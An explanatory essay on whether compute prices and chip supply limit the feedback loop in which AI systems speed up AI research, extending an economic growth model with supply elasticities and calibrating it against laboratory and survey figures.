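# Whether compute markets limit AI-driven acceleration of AI research

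## The feedback loop and the market it depends on

AI developers now use their AI systems for part of the research that produces better ones. Each improvement can speed up the next, and some forecasters expect this feedback to make progress much faster within a few years. The research requires compute, which is the computing capacity that specialised chips in data centres provide for training, testing and running AI systems. Developers have to buy or rent compute in a market where prices have risen in 2026 and factories take years to build. Scarce, expensive compute might weaken the feedback. But better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, so the market might strengthen the feedback instead.

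The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument does not consider budgets or the supply of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists, credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with later popularising the name "recursive self-improvement".

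That name is now ambiguous. Two of the nine point out, in a research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that some people apply it to any feedback and others only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. The paper is instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress whose growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour. On that definition, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because machines could take over all of AI research and progress could still slow down if new ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

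### One turn of the loop

The feedback loop begins when a developer runs many copies of a finished model as research assistants, which write code, analyse results and suggest changes to the training method. This takes inference compute, the same kind of capacity that serves paying customers. Testing the suggestions, often with trial training runs, takes experimental compute. Changes that pass raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. The developer then spends training compute on a full run with the improved method, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates takes about three months. The process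 then repeats with the new model.

Experiments use far more compute than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90 percent. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Nobody outside the companies knows how much inference compute research now uses. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but this is hard to interpret without the starting share. The economists assume that inference still accounts for a small part of research spending.

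Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Three months earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude writes 80 percent of its code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had by then become the bottleneck, so faster coding alone would no longer speed up the whole process much.

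These are the laboratories' own figures. The closest to an outside check is a METR review of November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the review's main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic supplied the internal data and redacted much of the result. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

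### The software loop and the investment loop

The steps above could repeat on a fixed stock of compute. In this software loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the loop with constant experimental compute and a supply of research labour that grows in proportion to software quality. This case matters because doubts about an intelligence explosion often start from hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025) respond in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems might become dramatically more capable on existing hardware.

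The investment loop is less direct. Better AI earns or attracts more money, the money buys more compute, and the compute makes better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors finance more of the laboratories' spending than current customers do. Investors with high expectations can therefore start this loop before the revenue arrives, and they can stop it if they change their minds.

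In the loop with a fixed stock of compute, a higher price can only change who uses the compute and for what. In the investment loop, the price determines how much compute each new dollar buys. If a developer's revenue doubles while the price of compute rises by 30 percent, the developer can afford 54 percent more compute, instead of the 100 percent more it could have bought at a constant price.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a single growing firm can buy more chips without much effect on their price. This is surely right for a small buyer, but it looks doubtful for the frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and identifies their buying as the most likely cause of this year's tight supply and higher rental prices. So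 the investment loop may raise its own costs when it is running fastest.

AI can also help increase the supply of compute. Davidson and colleagues describe one loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Money from AI products can pay for both loops, but the loops also require new designs or new factories, not just a willing buyer.

### Three claims about scarcity

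Debates about takeoff, the period in which AI moves from partly automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, tend to conflate three claims: that compute is scarce, that scarcity slows progress, and, the strongest of the three, that scarcity stops progress from accelerating.

The evidence that compute is scarce in 2026 is very good. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), collects statements from AI companies and their suppliers, who agree that demand exceeds supply. CNAS also argues that scarcity slows progress, since a developer short of compute must ration customers' access, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or serve a worse product. This is plausible, but the size of the slowdown is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same companies with all the chips they wanted.

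A compute shortage can slow AI progress without stopping its acceleration. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency would grow by 40 percent in one year, 60 in the next and 90 in the third if compute were plentiful, and that a shortage halves these rates to 20, 30 and 45. Growth still speeds up each year. To stop the acceleration, the shortage has to cut growth by a larger proportion as AI improves.

Compute markets might limit the acceleration, but the METR note by Cunningham and his co-author reviews possible bottlenecks in training, inference and experimental compute and finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming. Anthropic considered a future in which chip and energy shortages stall the trend and called it unlikely because no flattening is visible so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is weak reassurance, because the trend so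 far has coincided with very rapid growth in compute and is little evidence of what happens when that growth slows. Epoch AI gives a better reason to doubt a sudden halt: even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, the chips would keep improving, and companies could keep researching and training with what they had.

### From the AI developer to the chip factory

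AI developers are at the top of the market. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. The cloud providers that rent out compute include Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and the smaller CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned around 71 percent of global AI compute in late 2025.

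These companies get their chips from designers, above all Nvidia, whose products made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at that time, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google and Amazon also design their own. Most designers have no factories, so they send their blueprints to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For nearly all advanced AI chips, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and packages them with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of that memory. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features onto silicon.

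Finished chips also need electricity, roughly 1,000 watts each at full load. Power for data centres was the usual constraint in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS finds that chip production has since become the tighter one.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these links, and some have much less slack than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. AI companies could therefore still get more logic chips by outbidding smartphone makers for production slots. CNAS reports that this option is becoming more limited too, as AI orders reach TSMC's total capacity on certain production lines.

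### Buying, renting and signing contracts

A company can obtain compute in three ways, and "the price of compute" means something different in each. One way is to buy chips. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit for counting compute, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. The owner bears the risk that the chip becomes outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

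Renting by the hour avoids that risk but exposes the customer to changes in the market. Large developers mostly rely on big agreements with cloud providers, and many of these agreements add capacity over several years. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one.

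The hourly price is what an extra unit of compute costs today, but a developer with an older fixed-price contract may be paying far less for most of its chips. Long contracts also reserve factory capacity, and CNAS says this sometimes leaves additional logic and memory capacity unavailable at any price.

### Elasticities

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. Three elasticities matter here, and the numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

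The price elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent, over a stated period. If a 10 percent rise in the price of compute leads suppliers to offer 0.5 percent more within a month and 15 percent more within four years, the one-month elasticity is 0.05 and the four-year elasticity is 1.5. A supply elasticity therefore means very little unless its period is given.

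The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity demanded falls when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity of demand for compute is 0.5, a 10 percent price rise cuts purchases by 5 percent and raises total spending by 4.5 percent. If the elasticity is 2, the same price rise cuts purchases by 20 percent and total spending by 12 percent.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Take a laboratory whose research output depends equally on labour and experimental compute, and let AI multiply the labour by ten while the compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula gives

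$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{\text{labour}} + \frac{0.5}{\text{compute}}} = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{10} + \frac{0.5}{1}} \approx 1.8$$

times the original output, and no amount of extra labour can ever lift it above 2. With an elasticity of exactly 1, output rises by the square root of ten, about 3.2 times, and has no ceiling. Below one, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. This is why a disagreement over one number can decide whether someone believes in a powerful software loop.

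### Why the stock is fixed over weeks and variable over years

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 suppliers had sold AI chips equal to roughly 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running, assuming installation takes about a quarter of a year. It also estimates that the world's stock tripled that year. That is only about 2 percent a week, and buyers had ordered those chips long before. A price rise this week therefore adds almost nothing to next week's total, though owners may keep old machines running because of it. It can also move chips from one user to another, so a single laboratory can expand quickly even when the world's stock cannot.

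Higher prices do lead to new capacity, but only over years, because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer. The current shortage partly reflects past caution. According to CNAS, TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the surge of AI spending that followed ChatGPT. Supply is still growing fast by the standards of most industries. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. These figures may understate what the new chips can do for automated research. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

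At three months per training run, a developer could train eight to sixteen successive models in the time it takes to build one factory. A strong software loop would therefore produce much of its acceleration before the first factory it funded opened. If the software loop is weak, the pace depends on those factories.

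## How the price of compute enters the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine the software loop and the investment loop in a single condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Their model leaves out the price of compute, but adding a supply curve is easy and shows which parts of the feedback a rising price weakens.

### The core loop

The model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the improvement in it per month, and $L$ the amount of research labour. Then

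$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the percentage by which 1 percent more labour speeds up discovery, and $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. If the number of researchers is constant and $\beta$ is positive, growth slows. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, researchers who have quadrupled efficiency add twice as much each month as before, but the growth rate has halved. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply a positive $\beta$ in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and similar findings for software. A constant number of human researchers would therefore not produce accelerating progress.

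AI adds a route from efficiency back to research. Better algorithms raise AI capabilities, $C$, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The paper calls this the core loop, which is the simplest form of the software loop. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. $\varepsilon_{X,Z}$ denotes the elasticity of $X$ with respect to $Z$. If 1 percent more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 percent, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a low one weakens the whole loop, and if any of them is zero, the loop's strength is zero.

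Efficiency also affects its own improvement through the Jones equation, where the elasticity is $1-\beta$. Progress accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and a core loop of 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and growth gradually fades. A core loop of 0.6 would raise the sum to 1.1, and growth would speed up. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is a steady exponential.

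These elasticities can change, so a sum that is above 1 today may not be above 1 next year. If a training run has two necessary steps and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency rises quickly at first. But once the improved step takes little compute, the other step accounts for nearly all of the compute used, and improving the first step further hardly matters. Some algorithms also have a ceiling. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50 percent efficient, improvements can at most double its efficiency. The paper calls the result a growth spurt.

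### Adding revenue and compute

In the version above, nobody ever buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues then let more capable AI raise output, which pays for compute and data. The larger model needs a few more symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A$, $\dot{A}$ | Algorithmic efficiency, and its improvement per unit of time |
| $C$ | AI capabilities |
| $Y$ | Output, meaning either one AI company's revenue or the GDP of a whole economy |
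| $T$ | Training compute |
| $E$ | Experimental compute |
| $K$ | Inference compute for research |
| $D$ | Training data |

Because $\beta$ equals $1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$, condition (4) in the paper becomes

$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}}{\beta}}_{\text{core loop}} + \underbrace{\left(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}\right)\varepsilon_{Y,C}}_{\text{training compute and data}} + \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{\beta}\left(\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}\right)}_{\text{research compute}} > 1.$$

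The core loop is the same as before, except that $\beta$ is now in the divisor. The harder ideas get to find, the larger the divisor and the weaker the loop. The training term represents the loop in which investment pays for bigger training runs and more data, which could continue without new algorithms. The research term represents money that buys experiments and AI research assistants, which are then used to find better algorithms.

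The condition comes from a rule for several stocks that help each other grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a more general form of the rule in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The rule starts from a matrix that contains the elasticity of each stock's accumulation with respect to every stock. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. For example, if two stocks each speed up their own accumulation with an elasticity of 0.5 and the other's with an elasticity of 0.6, neither would accelerate alone. But when both rise by 1 percent, the accumulation of each rises by 1.1 percent, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and they accelerate together. So an investment loop that is too weak to produce acceleration alone can still matter a great deal.

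The core loop and the investment loop may also depend on different capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. An AI system that became much better at optimising training code, but no better at anything customers pay for, would strengthen the core loop without bringing in extra money for chips.

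Condition (4) makes two assumptions about markets. The first is that compute accumulates in proportion to output, so 10 percent more output means 10 percent more compute added each year. The paper compares this to the Solow model of economic growth, in which a constant share of output becomes new capital. The second is that a growing firm does not substantially change the prices of its inputs. For a single company, the first assumption depends on the second, because a company that spends a constant share of its revenue on chips gets chips in proportion to that revenue only if their price does not change.

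### Adding a supply curve

The paper does not relax these assumptions. The derivation that follows is an extension of its model and not a result from it. Let the supply of new compute be

$$Q = kP^{\eta},$$

where $Q$ is the quantity that suppliers sell in a year, $P$ is its price, $\eta$ is the price elasticity of supply, and $k$ stands for everything else that affects supply, such as chip technology. Buyers spend $S = PQ$. Solving the supply curve for the price gives $P = (Q/k)^{1/\eta}$, and putting this into the equation for spending gives

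$$Q = k^{1/(1+\eta)}\,S^{\varphi}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}.$$

The damping factor $\varphi$ is the percentage by which the quantity of compute rises when spending rises by 1 percent. The price absorbs the rest, $1-\varphi$. Tenfold spending has very different effects depending on $\eta$:

| Supply elasticity $\eta$ | Damping factor $\varphi$ | Compute bought with tenfold spending | Price after tenfold spending | Spending needed for tenfold compute |
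|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6.3 times | 1.6 times | 18 times |

Nobody could raise spending 100,000-fold, so with an elasticity of 0.25 money alone cannot buy a tenfold expansion.

If compute purchases respond to spending with elasticity $\varphi$ instead of 1, condition (4) becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}}{\beta} + \left(\varphi\,\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}\right)\varepsilon_{Y,C} + \varphi\,\frac{\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{\beta}\left(\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}\right) > 1.$$

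The damping factor $\varphi$ multiplies every term in which money buys compute. It does not multiply the core loop, which involves no purchases, or the data term, because chip factories do not limit the supply of data. If the supply of compute is perfectly elastic, $\varphi$ is 1 and the condition reduces to the original one. If supply cannot respond at all, $\varphi$ is 0 and extra money buys no additional compute.

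In the earlier example, the elasticity of supply was 0.05 over a month and 1.5 over four years, so $\varphi$ would be about 0.05 over the month and 0.6 over the four years. The investment loop can be almost absent in the short run and fairly strong in the long run. Part of the money that goes to higher prices becomes suppliers' profit, which may pay for the factories that make supply more elastic later.

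Technical progress in chips raises $k$, so the price of compute can fall even as spending rises sharply. This speeds up AI progress, but it isn't part of the feedback loop if the chips would have improved anyway. If production itself lowers costs, as with a learning curve, the effective $\varphi$ is higher than this formula gives.

Investors can counteract the effect of rising compute prices for a while. Cunningham and colleagues note that $Y$ can also stand for an AI company's budget, in which case $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ includes the money that a capability gain attracts from investors. Suppose a better model raises revenue by 10 percent, and excited investors raise the budget by 15 percent. With $\varphi = 0.8$, the company buys about 12 percent more compute, more than the 10 percent its revenue alone would have bought at a constant price. This cannot go on indefinitely, because investors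 eventually want revenue to catch up.

### One buyer and the whole industry

A small buyer has a damping factor near 1 even when the industry's supply is very inelastic. It can outbid other customers, who then buy slightly less, and it is too small to move the price much. If $s$ is the buyer's share of all purchases and $\delta$ is the price elasticity of demand of everyone else, the buyer faces a supply elasticity of

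$$\eta_{\text{buyer}} = \frac{\eta + (1-s)\,\delta}{s}.$$

If $\eta = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.5$, again only illustrative values, a buyer with 1 percent of the market faces an elasticity of about 75 and has a $\varphi$ of 0.99. A buyer with 20 percent has a $\varphi$ of 0.76. The industry as a whole has nobody to outbid, so its $\varphi$ is only 0.2.

This makes it easy for a company to overestimate how much compute its own growth will buy. If only the buyer with 20 percent of the market spends 10 percent more, it gets about 7.6 percent more compute. If every buyer does, each gets 1.9 percent more. The AI market looks closer to the second case. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, while Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

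The single buyer's $\varphi$ is the relevant one for forecasting which laboratory will pull ahead, but much of the compute the winner gains is lost by its rivals or other customers. The industry's much lower $\varphi$ is a better guide to whether AI progress as a whole accelerates. The assumption of unchanged input prices is therefore least reliable in a boom in which all the large developers grow at once, which is also when the stakes are highest.

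### How scarcity can reach the software loop

Since $\varphi$ does not multiply the core loop, expensive compute does not affect the software loop as long as research has enough compute. If research runs short, the elasticities in the core loop may fall, which would weaken the loop.

A laboratory might cut back on experiments because chips have become expensive or because paying customers need them. Its AI researchers would then have more ideas than they could test, and making the researchers cleverer would speed up discovery less than before. How much less depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this substitution at four laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A laboratory short of inference compute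 could also have an excellent AI researcher but be unable to run enough copies of it.

Training compute may limit the value of the algorithms themselves. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom the paper cites, estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has been 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many improvements seem to pay off only in large training runs. The paper illustrates an extreme version with the formula

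$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T.$$

If training compute $T$ is fixed at 100, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing. If capabilities worked this way, a compute shortage would eventually stop the software loop, however many ideas the AI researchers had.

The paper also suggests, more optimistically, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. This is plausible, but frontier companies have rarely needed to try it, so past rates of progress are a poor guide to how well it would work.

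Better inference algorithms can also let the same chips run more AI researchers, which has a similar effect to buying more inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an additional software loop, which could make progress accelerate even where the core loop is too weak to do so alone. The evidence so far suggests that this additional loop is weak. METR researchers let AI agents spend increasing amounts on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The evidence on agents is limited, since it comes from a single run on a single task. Still, if agents do exhaust the easy ideas this quickly, more inference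 compute would not help them much, whatever its price.

### The authors' calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimated only the core loop and held the stock of compute fixed, both for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Their result therefore concerns the software loop and does not include the price of compute.

For the estimate they combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort, $R$. The condition for acceleration becomes

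$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{\beta} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The fraction is the return to research. If growth has been steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both tripled each year, so the return is 1. This assumption is based on an estimate of threefold annual progress in pretraining algorithms, staff numbers that grew two- to threefold a year, and a global stock of chips that grew about 3.3-fold.

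The paper estimates $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more points. The paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute and defines capabilities as the exponential of the score, which makes the elasticity 6.5.

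The paper has almost no evidence on the remaining value, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, the extra research effort from more capable AI, so it calculates how large that value would have to be. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research productivity for each ECI point. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, AI would have to multiply research productivity about sevenfold every year.

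The paper compares this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

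The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the authors say. It comes from employees' impressions, and it measures how much faster people work, which is only part of what research requires. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collects several lower estimates. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR suspected that its sample was biased downward, and one member of the forecasting group estimates that the current gain in coding is twofold. A twofold gain would be only 4 percent per point.

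But the average over 16 points may not show a recent increase. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's surveys gave 1.25 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Cunningham and colleagues also think the response to capability is rising, and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent figure. The paper cites another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, this would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the fourfold survey figure would be enough for acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would lower the return and raise the threshold. If inference compute were a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold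 in a year without speeding up progress, the threshold would rise to about 20 percent.

A second method in the same paper gives an even less favourable result for the software loop. If laboratories choose their inputs to minimise costs, then $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ equals inference compute's share of research spending multiplied by a number the authors put between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15 percent threshold, inference would need at least half of all research spending. Even the 9 percent would require a share of 30 to 60 percent, although the authors assume the share is still small. So either the survey greatly overstates AI's contribution or the 0.15 to 0.3 range, which derives from work published in 2023, is out of date, and both may well be true.

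METR's research note describes its calibration as very loose and a first draft. Better data would help, but *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) found no systematic reporting from laboratories on how much research AI has automated or how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs.

Other work on the software loop is inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI's growing ability to do more kinds of research task from the falling amount of compute it needs for tasks it can already do. With compute and human labour fixed, progress accelerated by itself in 49 percent of the paper's simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. They conclude from their own model that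 ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

METR's review of Anthropic bears on whether software or compute is behind recent progress. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before has a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed, mostly from evidence that Anthropic redacted, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports some critics' reply that Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's statement about training compute, which Noahpinion quotes, does not fully answer them, since the extra money could have paid for experiments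 and AI researchers. A doubling of speed would also fit a core loop strength well below 1, because a one-off gain in research productivity raises the pace without making it rise indefinitely.

### Prices and the calibration together

The calibration leaves out the investment loop, but its inputs allow a rough guess at how much that loop would add. This calculation is not from Cunningham and colleagues or from the sources of the revenue figures below.

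The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. Tenfold training compute adds about 15 points, so it has corresponded to tenfold revenue, which makes the training-compute term about 1 before damping. OpenAI's recent growth implies a lower figure of about 0.5, because its revenue tripled in a year during which ECI would have risen by 14 points on its recent trend.

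The research-compute term is the same number multiplied by compute's share of research spending, if the return to research is 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute was the other two thirds, the research term is about 0.7 on the higher revenue figure and 0.35 on the lower. The core loop adds 0.6 if AI has made research four times as productive, or 0.3 if it has made it twice as productive. Leaving out data, the supply elasticity at which all the loops together reach 1 is then:

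| Revenue growth | Fourfold AI productivity gain | Twofold AI productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold per 15 points | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Threefold per 14 points | 0.9 | 4.6 |

With the most generous inputs, AI research would accelerate even if compute supply were quite inelastic, but with the least generous, supply would have to be more elastic than in any row of the earlier table of spending and prices. The price response of chipmakers could therefore determine whether research accelerates, even though acceleration can occur without it in the paper's calibration.

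The inputs in the upper left of the table probably make the loop look stronger than it is. Revenue and capabilities rose together, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also rose because more people heard about AI and companies devoted more compute to customers. Some of one laboratory's revenue also comes at the expense of another's. The frontier ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, whereas self-sustaining acceleration should eventually bend the line upward. The model defines capabilities as the exponential of the score, so a straight line means that capabilities are growing at a constant rate.

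If $Y$ is GDP, the investment loop is very weak for now. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years. If the ECI rises by 42 points in that time, the training-compute term is about 0.001. AI companies can grow very fast while they are small relative to the economy, but a loop that needs a large share of the world's chips, power and savings will eventually need the rest of the economy to grow too.

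The sum of the loops also doesn't measure speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that models have neglected the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. The core loop takes months, while an investment loop that has to pay for new factories takes years. If $\eta$ is close to zero within a year, the core loop has to reach 1 almost on its own for progress to accelerate in that year. A larger $\eta$ over several years could still push the total above 1, but the acceleration would then be limited by how fast factories can be built.

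## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

A compute shortage can weaken the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software when a laboratory has more ideas than it has compute to test. The size of the effect depends on how well AI researchers can replace testing with careful thought. If they do this well, expensive compute slows chip purchases but hardly affects software progress.

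### A ceiling on research effort

Economists usually describe this trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let $L$ be research labour, human and AI combined, and $E$ experimental compute, both measured so that today's amount is 1. Research effort is then

$$R = \left[\alpha E^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma},$$

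where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution and $\alpha$ is the weight of compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, $\rho$ is −3/7. As labour grows without limit and compute stays at 1, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero, and research effort approaches

$$R = 0.5^{-7/3} = 2^{7/3} \approx 5.0.$$

If $\rho$ is rounded to −0.4, as in much of the debate about AI research, the ceiling is about 5.7. Small differences in the elasticity matter a great deal once labour becomes abundant:

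| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | none |

The loop weakens well before research effort nears the ceiling. At the starting point, 1 percent more labour adds 0.5 percent to research effort. With an elasticity of 0.7, this gain falls to 0.27 percent after a tenfold increase in labour and 0.12 percent after a hundredfold increase. A core loop that began 20 percent above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would be about 35 percent below it once labour had grown tenfold.

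Compute becomes more important as research labour grows. Losing a tenth of its experimental compute reduces the laboratory's research effort by about 5 percent at the start, 7 percent after labour has grown tenfold and 9 percent after it has grown a hundredfold. A rise in compute prices therefore does more damage as AI researchers improve, which could stop progress from accelerating.

### The argument from manufacturing

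Researchers at Epoch AI argued in a blog post that compute is likely to become a bottleneck. Tom Davidson quotes and answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The Epoch researchers conceded that they knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research. But they thought expectations about AI should take into account that inputs are often hard to substitute elsewhere in the economy. They cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval that put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With a similar elasticity in AI research, they said, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

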